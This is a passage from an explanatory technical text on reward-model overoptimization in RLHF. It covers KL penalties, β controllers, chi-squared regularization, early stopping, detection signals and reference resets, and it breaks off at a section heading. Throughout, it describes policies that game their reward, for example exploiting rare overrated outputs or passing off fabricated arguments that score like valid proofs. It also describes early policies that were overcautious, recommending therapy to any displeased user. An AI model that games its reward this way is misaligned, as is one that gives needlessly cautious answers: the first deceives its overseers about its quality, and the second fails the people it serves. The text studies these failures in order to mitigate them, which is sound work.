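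The reading also separates two ways training can go wrong: the posterior can be a bad target, or training can fail to reach it. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the target is bad, so a better optimiser would only bring the policy closer to a bad result. A run that stopped halfway would do better, so how much the penalty adds to early stopping, the subject of the next section, remains unclear.

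Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little help in choosing β. It also doesn't explain why, in RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance. The formula does produce this pattern if proxy rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In that case, the average reward of π\* is σ²/β higher than the reference policy's at a KL distance of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 × KL distance). But this compares optimal policies for different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues measured successive points in training.

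Bayes' rule also doesn't correct bad evidence. A single β discounts every score by the same factor, so it can't discount a score of 5 on a rare response more heavily than a score of 1 on a common one, even if the first is less reliable.

### Charging the penalty token by token

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the penalty splits into one charge per token:

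$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

In standard RLHF, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward for each token the policy samples. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference policy gives it 0.2, the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × log 3, or 0.11. If the token is half as likely under the policy as under the reference policy, the penalty is −0.07, which raises the reward slightly. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the penalties equal β times the KL distance, which is never negative.

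GRPO puts the penalty elsewhere. It usually adds the penalty directly to the training loss, as Lambert explains, and so differentiates it along with the rest of the loss. Implementations often replace the plain log-ratio with another estimate of the KL distance. Writing *ρ* for π_ref/π on a sampled token, *MDPO* (2025) sets out the standard choices:

$$k_1 = -\log\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho$$

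The average of *k*₁ is exactly the KL distance, but individual values are noisy and can be negative. *k*₂ and *k*₃ are never negative, and the average of *k*₃ is also exactly the KL distance. For the two tokens above, *k*₃ is 0.43 and 0.31, so neither token lowers the total penalty.

An estimate of the KL divergence can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient. If an implementation puts *k*₃ in the loss and differentiates it with the sampled tokens held fixed, each token contributes (1 − *ρ*)∇log π. Averaged over the policy's samples, this is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), so the penalty reduces that divergence, while the reported value of *k*₃ estimates KL(π ‖ π_ref).

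*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested whether this matters by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems for 150 steps with β = 0.1. Every setup with a correct average gradient did better than *k*₃ in the loss. Putting *k*₁ in the reward gave the best results on problems like those in training, and putting *k*₃ in both the reward and the loss gave the best results on other tasks. The test used only one model and rewarded correct answers, but it shows that two teams reporting the same β may be applying different penalties.

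### Choosing and adapting β

Ouyang and colleagues chose β for InstructGPT by comparing human ratings of policies trained with different values. Both β = 0 and β = 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Ziegler and colleagues had used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

These numbers don't transfer between projects, because the optimum depends only on *r*/β. Doubling every score from the reward model has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the reward scale by normalising their reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses.

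Even on a fixed scale, they found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances. For some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

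If the target KL is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9, the relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At this maximum rate, β doubles in 35 updates. Ziegler and colleagues set the target at 6 nats when they trained for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Their labelers judged only the style of the text, and the penalty was also meant to keep it coherent and on topic.

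A controller requires choosing a target instead of β, and it can overcorrect. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes PPO runs in which the policy moved so far that the penalty dominated the objective, and the reward fell midway through training. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) combines a controller with a cut-off. The paper reports trying initial coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarding any run that ended more than 20 nats from the original model, because such runs had tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

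Adaptive KL controllers are still used, sometimes with a different reference policy. *ReNCE* (2026) starts with β = 0.001 and targets a divergence of 0.01, but measures it from a recent version of the policy. This limits the size of each update but not how far the policy can move over many updates.

### When errors are heavy-tailed

In the three-response example, some value of β always prevents disaster, because the reward model's error has a fixed size. The proof by Kwa and colleagues that heavy-tailed errors can remove this safety has five steps:

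1. The proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error.
2. Under the reference policy, the proxy reward is heavy-tailed because of the errors. The chance of a score above *u* shrinks more slowly than any exponential in *u*.
3. A policy can then collect an enormous average score from a tiny share of its responses, at almost no cost in KL distance.
4. The gold reward is light-tailed, so a policy very close to the reference policy can't have a much higher gold reward.
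5. Some policies therefore have as high a proxy reward as one likes and almost no KL penalty, yet are no more useful than the reference policy.

The third step is surprising. Suppose the chance of a score above *u* is 1/*u*³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that raises their share to 1% gains at least 10 points of average reward from them, with a KL distance of only 0.15 nats. Raising the share of scores above a million to 0.001% yields the same 10 points with a KL distance of only 0.0003 nats, so exploiting more extreme errors requires less KL distance. If the chance were instead e⁻ᵘ, a light tail, the same gain would require about 10 nats at either threshold.

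The argument doesn't require errors to be independent of quality. It also applies to language models, because the score depends only on the finished text and the policy can in principle assign any probability to each text. But it proves only that such policies exist, and training might not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under a fixed β, the proxy reward and the KL distance would both keep growing, so quality could still improve.

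They consider it more dangerous to use a controller that holds the KL distance at a target. Once the controller caps drift, the policy can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can make room for them by using less of its permitted drift to improve quality. Limiting the reward itself removes the problem but ignores real differences beyond the limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested their own worry on two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings that the larger model overrated. The highest-scoring one they found received 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs, but Llama was astronomically unlikely to write it.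 A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward, while its KL divergence from Llama would rise by 13 nats.

This makes the catastrophic case improbable for these two reward models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts and another kind of scorer could behave differently. It doesn't show that a KL penalty is enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that light-tailed errors are harmless as the penalty approaches zero, if the errors are independent of quality and the gold reward has no upper limit. Yet Gao and colleagues observed clear overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues suggest that real errors depend on quality, as they do in the three-response example, where the overrated answer is also the worst.

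Selecting for high reward can also fail when the reward model's error averages zero at every level of quality. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, and adds noise only to ordinary ones. If the noise is large enough, the highest scores will go mostly to ordinary responses whose scores it raised, and selecting more strongly for high scores will not produce excellent responses.

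### A chi-squared penalty

The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of how much more common a response has become, so it charges little for a huge change to a rare response. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose to penalise the ratio itself, using the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\Big)^2$$

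If a response has become 1,000 times as common, the KL penalty for each occurrence is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, whereas this other penalty is proportional to 1,000.

The reason for choosing this divergence is that it limits how much the reward model's error can grow when the policy moves. Labels on the reference policy's responses can make the squared error small on average for that policy. For a new policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

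$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\mathrm{error}|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|\mathrm{error}|\Big] \le \sqrt{C \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\mathrm{error}^2\big]}, \qquad C = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$$

The KL distance sets no such limit. If a policy raises a one-in-a-million response to 1% of its outputs, the KL distance increases by only 0.08 nats, but *C* rises from 1 to about 101.

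In the three-response example, the optimum under a chi-squared penalty multiplies each reference probability by 1 + (*r* − *r̄*)/β, where *r̄* is the reference policy's average score of 0.304, as long as none of these factors is negative. At β = 0.5 the factors are 0.39, 2.39 and 10.4. The good answer rises to 72% of outputs and the bad one only to 1%, for a gold reward of 0.69. The KL distance is 0.39 nats, close to the 0.43 nats at which the KL-penalised policy had a gold reward of 0.31. The improvement therefore comes from which responses gain probability, not from staying closer to the reference policy. A small enough β still causes failure. At β = 0.01 the bad answer makes up 40% of outputs and the gold reward is −0.21.

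Huang and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about label efficiency. With *n* labels, the trained policy falls short of any comparison policy's gold reward by at most roughly

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

*C* is calculated for the comparison policy, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ is the permitted chance of failure, *R* is the largest possible true reward, and *V* limits the range of rewards that the candidate policies imply. The number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to *C*. In the example, a policy that always gives the good answer has *C* = 3.3, while one that always gives the bad answer has *C* = 1,000 and would take about 300 times as many labels to match. The trained policy can compete with every policy that the labels cover well, and it is never much worse than the reference policy. Methods with a KL penalty have weaker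 guarantees, which depend on the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve an equivalent guarantee for arbitrary preferences that may be circular. The factor e^2*R* is also large unless rewards span a narrow range, and the best β depends on the comparison policy's *C*, which a developer doesn't know in advance.

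They tested the idea in a method that trains directly on labels without a separate reward model. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4o as the judge. At β = 0.05, one pass over the labels gave win rates of 56.5% with the added chi-squared term and 55.8% with the KL penalty alone. After four passes, the rates were 48.0% and 38.0%. At β = 0.005, the chi-squared version stayed above 50%, while the KL-only version fell from 14.7% after one pass to 0.5% after four.

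The chi-squared version degraded much less when β was badly chosen or training ran too long, but its advantage at the standard setting was within the noise. At equal β it is the stronger penalty and kept the policy closer to the reference, so part of the difference might disappear if each method used its own best β. The comparison covered only one small model and one task, which is weak evidence for replacing the usual penalty.

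### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Many developers have since dropped the KL penalty for mathematics and programming, which make up a large part of their training. A program can check the final answer or run the code, so the reward comes from a rule instead of a fitted model. A correct answer remains correct however far the policy has moved from the reference policy, so the main reason for staying near it no longer applies.

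*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists five projects that trained without the penalty: Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo. Open-Reasoner-Zero's tests suggested that the penalty was unnecessary at large scale and held back growth in response length. Xiaomi's report, *MiMo* (2025), states that removing the penalty let the policy reach its full potential without making training unstable. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing it common practice, citing GLM-4.5 among others, and reports that doing so allowed freer updates without overoptimization or instability.

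*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with β = 0.001, then continuing from that checkpoint with either the same penalty or none. With the penalty, the policy moved back towards the original model and the KL distance fell rapidly towards zero. According to the survey, its score on a mathematics competition levelled off, and the team abandoned the penalty. Other teams deal with this pull by resetting the reference policy.

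One theoretical argument for removing the KL penalty is weaker than it looks, because the loss of accuracy it predicts is tiny when β is small. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a KL penalty on the whole policy always keeps the optimal policy short of perfect accuracy. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy's odds of a correct answer are at most e^(1/β) times the reference policy's. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time, the optimal policy is right 45% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.96% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, the shortfall is too small to measure. The slide in the Skywork run must therefore come from how training proceeds. One possible cause is that in GRPO the reward contributes no gradient when every rollout in a group receives the same reward, so only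 the penalty acts on those prompts.

The reason for removing the penalty is sometimes practical. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed it because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of its two processors.

According to the survey, the teams behind Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and also reported substantial improvements. *Euston* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether mathematical statements are true, with a simple right-or-wrong reward and β = 0.001. Because such a weak penalty gives the policy a lot of freedom, the project tested separately whether the model had kept its general abilities. A rule-based reward checks only the answer, so it doesn't measure other abilities the policy may lose as it drifts.

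*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the reward was rare and came only at the end, with errors increasing during training. However, these models were trained from scratch, and the KL penalty measured divergence from the policy that had generated the current rollouts. The result therefore supports limiting how far the policy moves while it reuses one batch, but it is not evidence for keeping the policy close to a fixed starting point.

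None of these results justifies dropping the penalty when the reward model is fitted to labels, because the policy can still move to responses that the reward model overrates, as in the three-response example. Lambert's textbook still presents subtracting the penalty from the reward as the standard form of RLHF, and Wang and colleagues kept it in their 2026 experiments. The most direct test with human ratings is still the 2022 one by Ouyang and colleagues, where policies did badly both with no penalty and with a very strong one. Their best coefficient is specific to their reward model, so a team with a new reward model has to repeat the search and collect new judgements of the resulting policies.

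## Early stopping

If a policy gets worse after a certain amount of training, a developer can go back to an earlier version. *Early stopping* means saving checkpoints (copies of the policy from different moments in training) and keeping the one with the highest estimated gold reward. Despite the name, training often continues past the chosen checkpoint, because the developer can identify the peak only after later checkpoints turn out worse.

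In supervised learning, developers typically choose a checkpoint by its loss or accuracy on held-out examples, as *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. This takes little extra work because the same labels apply to every checkpoint. In RLHF, each checkpoint generates new responses that nobody has judged, so checking the newest policy against human opinion requires new labels.

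The last checkpoint isn't always the best one, even when the reward is accurate. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) studied simulated control tasks, where performance can fall and recover several times in one run. Researchers usually report either the final policy or the best of a few tested during training, and both could be considerably worse than the best policy the run produced. The paper recommends setting aside a fixed computing budget for validation. In a simulator, this only requires running the policy more often, but in RLHF the only simulator of human judgement is another fitted model.

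### The label cost of choosing a checkpoint

Suppose people compare responses from two checkpoints to the same prompts, and in the long run prefer the newer one with probability *p*. With *n* comparisons, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.5/√*n*. To count as different from a tie at the 5% significance level, it must lie 1.96 standard errors from one half. For the test to detect a real difference 80% of the time (80% power), the true share must lie a further 0.84 standard errors out. This gives

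$$|p - 0.5| = 2.8 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n = \Big(\frac{1.4}{p - 0.5}\Big)^2$$

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained one of their reward models on about 44,000 comparisons.

| True preference | Comparisons needed | Share of 44,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 200 | 0.4% |
| 55–45 | 780 | 1.8% |
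| 53–47 | 2,200 | 5% |
| 51–49 | 19,600 | 45% |

Telling a 53–47 preference from a tie therefore takes about 2,200 labels, slightly more than the 2,000 that Gao and colleagues needed before their reward models learned anything useful. At one to ten dollars per label, that costs $2,200 to $22,000. A team that tests ten checkpoints, each against the one before, needs nine such comparisons and almost 20,000 labels. Even if all ten checkpoints are equally good, there is about a 20% chance that at least one comparison wrongly shows a decline.

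Careless labelling increases the number of comparisons needed. If a quarter of the labels are reversed at random, a 55–45 preference shows up as 52.5–47.5, and the number needed rises from 780 to about 3,100.

Detecting a severe drop in gold reward takes far fewer comparisons than finding the exact peak. In the earlier worked example for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaked at 1.36 at a KL distance of 7.4 nats, then fell to 1.23 at 16 nats and zero at 54.6 nats. Suppose each policy's gold rewards on a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, and judges always choose the better response. The checkpoint at 7.4 nats would then beat the one at 16 nats about 54% of the time, and detecting this difference would take about 1,400 comparisons. It would beat the one at 54.6 nats 83% of the time, which would take fewer than 20 comparisons to detect. The differences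 that take the most comparisons to detect also matter least on average, although an average can hide a rare and serious failure.

Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of their policies and converted the results to Elo scores, which rate each snapshot by its wins and losses against the others. The policies improved significantly during training, but the scores did not match the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues describe this kind of test as slow and expensive, and most later work has looked for cheaper signals.

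### A limit on KL distance

The simplest rule is to stop when the policy reaches a chosen KL distance from the reference policy, which developers already compute. A team that has located the peak once may be able to reuse that distance in its next run with the same reward model and algorithm, since the two policy sizes in the 2022 experiment peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues also found that, without a penalty, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

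The limit doesn't carry over to a better reward model, because the peak then comes later. It can also mislead within a single run, because KL distance measures how much the policy has changed, whether or not the change was good. In the earlier three-response example, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 was 0.43 nats from the reference policy and had a gold reward of 0.31. A policy that gave the good answer 75% of the time and left the overrated bad answer at its original 0.1% would be at the same distance but have a gold reward of 0.75.

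### Scores from other evaluators

Bai and colleagues also tried a test that required fewer resources and resembled evaluation on a held-out set. They split their comparisons into two halves and fitted a separate reward model to each. They trained policies against the "train" model and used the "test" model only to score them. If the train model has learned a chance pattern in its half of the labels, a policy that exploits the pattern should score higher on the train model but not on the test model.

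The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples (rollouts, not labels). After that, the train model gave the policy higher scores than the test model did. The same pattern appeared in every experiment, with policies and reward models at seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually did poorly when the 52-billion-parameter model scored them.

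To decide when to stop, a team should look for the point where the test model's score levels off or falls. A gap between the scores alone isn't a reason to stop, because regressional Goodhart produces a gap even while quality is still rising.

This test can also miss overoptimization entirely, because the two reward models may share errors, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Both halves of the data came from the same people judging the same models' responses. In the earlier example of answer length, both reward models would keep rewarding longer answers, and their scores would agree while the answers got worse.

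The split also leaves fewer labels for the reward model used in training. Under the formula Aouad and colleagues fitted to peak gold reward, halving 44,000 labels lowers that peak about a third as much as cutting 300,000 to 30,000. A team could avoid this loss by finding the stopping point with half the labels, then refitting the reward model to all of them and training the policy again. The old stopping point would probably be somewhat early for the new reward model, since more labels reduce overoptimization.

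Another check from the same work compares the policy's scores with those of the responses that people judged. Early in the project, the policies repeatedly gave exaggerated replies to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. On prompts that invited harmful answers, a policy's scores were at the upper extreme of those in the labelled data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. On ordinary requests for help, its scores were still well within the usual range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and probably too little for helpfulness. No single checkpoint could have been right for both. They partly remedied the problem by increasing the share of prompts that asked for help.

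A developer can extend the split test by scoring the current rollouts with several reward models and measuring how much the scores differ. Each model's scores may be shifted by an arbitrary amount on each prompt, so the developer should first subtract the model's score for a reference response to the same prompt. Growing disagreement suggests that the policy has moved to responses where the labels leave the score uncertain. The split experiment is some evidence for this, since its two models agreed early in training but disagreed later. However, the models can still share errors, which this comparison would not reveal. Developers more often build the disagreement into the reward itself, which the next section covers.

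Benchmark scores can also show when to stop training. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes that platforms running many customers' RLHF jobs should stop a job when its scores on separate evaluations indicate overoptimization. In a simulation with both healthy and overoptimized runs, 98% of the runs it flagged were overoptimized, and it flagged 1.5% of the healthy ones. On workloads made up mostly of RLHF, it cut wasted computation by 22%. Stopping every run at a fixed point produced far more false alarms, and watching for a plateau in the training loss caught only about half as many overoptimized runs. These figures depend on how well the simulation represents real training, and *EvalStop* names validation on real training records as the next step. A benchmark of factual questions would miss a policy that stays accurate but becomes long-winded or flattering.

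*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* ranks checkpoints using logged training results, with extra attention to examples that are currently difficult for the model. This can reduce the influence of random variation between checkpoints, but it doesn't reveal overoptimization if the logs contain only the proxy reward.

### Signals inside the networks

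Some researchers look for signs of overoptimization in a network's internal numbers. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, designed a reward model that first compresses each response into a short vector and then computes the score from that vector. They train it to keep information that predicts people's choices and to discard the rest:

$$\max\; I(S;Y) - \gamma\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

Here *X* is the text, *S* the vector, *Y* the judge's choice, and *I* the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The coefficient γ sets how heavily training penalises irrelevant information. For instance, if people prefer detailed answers, the vector should record how detailed an answer is but not its length, which usually increases with detail.

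Responses that look overoptimized tend to lie far from the reference policy's responses in this space. To measure this, Miao and colleagues group the policy's current responses into clusters. They take the distance *d* from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the reference policy, multiply it by the number of responses |*C*| in the cluster, and add up the results:

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$$

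The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) is the sum of each cluster's size multiplied by its distance. Suppose a policy's 100 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, for an index of 50. If 10 of them then move to a cluster at a distance of 20, the index rises to 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 20 = 245.

The proposed stopping rule divides the latest change in the index by the average of all earlier changes and stops training when the ratio exceeds 10. If the index had been changing by about 5 at each check, a jump of 195 would give a ratio of 39 and end the run. In one run against an ordinary reward model, the index rose abruptly between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Across 16 sets of prompts, such jumps occurred when outlying responses appeared.

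The rule detects sudden changes, so it can miss a gradual decline. If the index rises by the same amount at every check, the ratio is always 1, however high the index gets. Miao and colleagues also acknowledge that detection is delayed, so a team should keep the checkpoint from before the jump. The index works only in the compressed space, because outliers inside an ordinary reward model are often harmless. A team can still train the policy against an ordinary reward model and use InfoRM only for monitoring, as the researchers did in that run.

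The evidence that outliers are overoptimized comes from GPT-4, which Miao and colleagues asked to look for excessive caution, departures from the user's request, and repetitive or meaningless text. The index may therefore detect these obvious failures better than fluent answers that are subtly wrong. Finding the peak is unnecessary if the reward model is good enough to postpone it. In simulations with a larger gold reward model, training against InfoRM raised both proxy and gold rewards throughout, whereas the gold reward fell under an ordinary reward model.

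The same group later proposed a signal from the policy itself in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines the energy of a layer's input or output as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. The energy loss is the input's energy minus the output's, averaged over the tokens in a response. If the final layer turns (3, −1, 2) into (1, −1, 1) for one token, the energy loss for that token is 6 − 3 = 3.

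In one paper, the energy loss in the final layer rose during reinforcement learning in all four of the 7- to 8-billion-parameter models tested. It rose most in responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model. The paper links this rise to responses that depend less on the prompt. It proves that, under certain conditions, a larger energy loss lowers the maximum possible dependence, though the actual dependence may not fall.

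Energy loss is hard to use as a stopping rule because it also rises while the policy is improving, so a team must know how much of an increase is too much. Miao and colleagues instead subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to how far the energy loss has moved from the reference policy's. With Llama3-8B on general instructions, GPT-4 judged the resulting policy better than one trained with a KL penalty in 51% of comparisons and worse in 20%. This is evidence that limiting energy loss helps, but it doesn't show that a rise in energy loss marks the policy's peak.

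Training already computes the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the training objective changes with the policy's parameters, so monitoring it takes no extra computation. A sustained rise can indicate that the policy has entered a region where small changes have large effects on the reward. An unusual batch or too high a learning rate can also cause a rise, so a rise alone doesn't show overoptimization.

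### Whether a KL penalty does the same job

A KL penalty and early stopping both limit how far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues tested whether the penalty does anything more by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size at several penalty strengths. Gold reward followed the same curve against KL distance in every run. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner but never raised it at a given distance, so they described the penalty's effect on gold reward as akin to early stopping.

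At the same KL distance, penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalised runs, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was larger. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of all their other experiments for this reason.

Theory predicts the higher proxy reward under a KL penalty, because the optimal penalised policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL distance from the initial policy. Surprisingly, the extra proxy reward brought no extra gold reward. This may be because a penalised run takes more steps to cover the same distance, which gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the proxy's errors. If so, the equivalence between the penalty and early stopping should weaken as reward models improve, since with a perfect reward model the proxy and gold rewards are the same, and a higher proxy reward at a given distance is a real improvement.

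Equal gold rewards also don't show that the two methods produce the same policy. In the three-response example, the good answer is worth 1, the adequate answer 0 and the bad answer −2. A policy that gives the good answer 40% of the time and never gives the bad one has an average gold reward of 0.4. So does a policy that gives the good answer 60% of the time and the bad one 10% of the time. Their average proxy rewards are 0.4 and 1.1. The two policies could be at the same KL distance if the first had also changed its wording in ways that affect neither reward. A developer who cares about avoiding the bad answer would still prefer the first policy.

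The problem applies to any single score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same reward because the scoring method can't distinguish them. The gold reward model in the 2022 experiment also reduced each response to one number. The higher proxy rewards in the penalised runs are evidence that the policies did differ.

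Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. Even in their runs without a KL penalty, PPO indirectly restrained the policy by limiting each update, which slows its drift from the reference policy. The researchers didn't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. An algorithm with looser limits might give a different result.

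Later evidence doesn't settle the question. Lambert writes in a textbook that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, which contradicts the 2022 finding, but cites no experiment. Bai and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of only 0.001 and suspected that they might not need the penalty. KL distances were usually below 100 nats, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1. Their policies still improved, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' result but doesn't test it.

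The 2024 InfoRM experiments fit the idea that a strong KL penalty is like stopping too soon. In simulation, raising the penalty coefficient to 0.001 made training more stable, but raising it further reduced the final gold reward. In tests with human labels, GPT-4 compared InfoRM policies with policies trained against an ordinary reward model on requests for help. InfoRM won 54.5% of comparisons when the ordinary policy had no KL penalty, 49% when its coefficient was 0.001, and 62% when it was 0.1. The strongest penalty therefore seems to have been worse than none. But the comparison doesn't hold KL distance fixed, so the penalty could also have produced this result by distorting the policy in some other way.

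*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares early stopping with a KL penalty more directly. It used a new detector, based on InfoRM's compressed space, to choose when to stop training Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model. On two sets of prompts, GPT-4 judged the stopped policy better than one trained with a KL penalty. The paper attributes this to the penalty restricting which policies training could reach.

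This is evidence that well-timed stopping can beat a KL penalty in practice, but it doesn't refute the 2022 finding, because the two policies may have ended at different KL distances. If the penalty kept one policy short of the peak while the detector let the other reach it, stopping would yield a higher gold reward even if both runs followed the same curve. To test the equivalence, researchers would have to compare gold rewards at equal KL distances, as Gao and colleagues did, and repeat this with newer models and other training settings.

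If the equivalence holds, finding the right amount of training takes less compute with early stopping. A single run without a penalty passes through a range of KL distances, and a team can compare its checkpoints afterwards. Tuning β takes a separate run for each value, and comparing the resulting policies still requires labels. With a penalty, however, the policy tends to settle at a limited distance even if nobody notices the peak, whereas a run without one continues into the decline.

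## Other restraints on the policy, and more cautious reward models

A limit on how far the policy moves does not depend on whether the reward model is accurate where the policy ends up, so a limit strict enough to prevent overoptimization can also keep the policy from reaching good responses far from its starting point. Researchers have tried to get more training out of the same labels in two ways. Some change how the policy moves, so that it tends to settle where the reward model is accurate. Others make the reward more cautious, so that the policy gains less from responses with doubtful scores.

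### Resetting the reference policy

With *reference resets*, the developer keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reference policy with a copy of the current policy every *R* training steps. The penalty drops to zero at each reset and grows again as the policy moves away from its new reference. Liu and colleagues introduced resets in 2025 for reasoning tasks, to stop the penalty from dominating the reward late in training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested resets in RLHF, usually every 200 steps.

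In theory, resets should achieve nothing that a weaker penalty couldn't. If training reaches the KL-penalised optimum before every reset, each period multiplies the response probabilities by exp(*r*/β) again:

$$\pi_i(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{i-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{i\,r(y)/\beta}$$

After *i* periods (*i* − 1 resets), the policy equals the optimum of a single run with coefficient β/*i*. In the earlier three-response example, where the reward model greatly overrates a rare bad answer, a first period at β = 2 ends with a gold reward of 0.39. The second period reaches the optimum for β = 1, with a gold reward of 0.31, and the fourth reaches the optimum for β = 0.5, with a gold reward of −1.68. Resets would therefore lead to the same failure as a weak penalty, but more slowly.

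Real training gave a different result. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models from two open families, Pythia and Qwen 2.5, on the TL;DR task, which is to summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries and later compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The table shows the share of these comparisons that each policy won.

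| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four policies. The exception was Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which already won 82.5% of comparisons when trained with the ordinary penalty. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with resets beat the 2.8-billion-parameter one without them.

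For Pythia 1B, no fixed value of β matched the results with resets. Ackermann and colleagues also kept the original reference policy and lowered the coefficient to β/*i* in period *i*, which gives the same series of theoretical optima as resets. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets. In another comparison, a run with resets and a run with a weaker penalty had similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. The benefit of resets must therefore come from the path that training takes rather than from the theoretical optimum.

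Ackermann and colleagues think the gradient norm explains the difference. In a Pythia 1B run, the norm jumped after each reset, then fell once the proxy reward had levelled off. As it fell, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses, as measured against the gold model's labels. Longer periods between resets gave better results but took more computation. The steps after the proxy reward levels off seem to be the useful ones, so a plateau is a poor reason to stop this kind of run.

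### Gradient regularization

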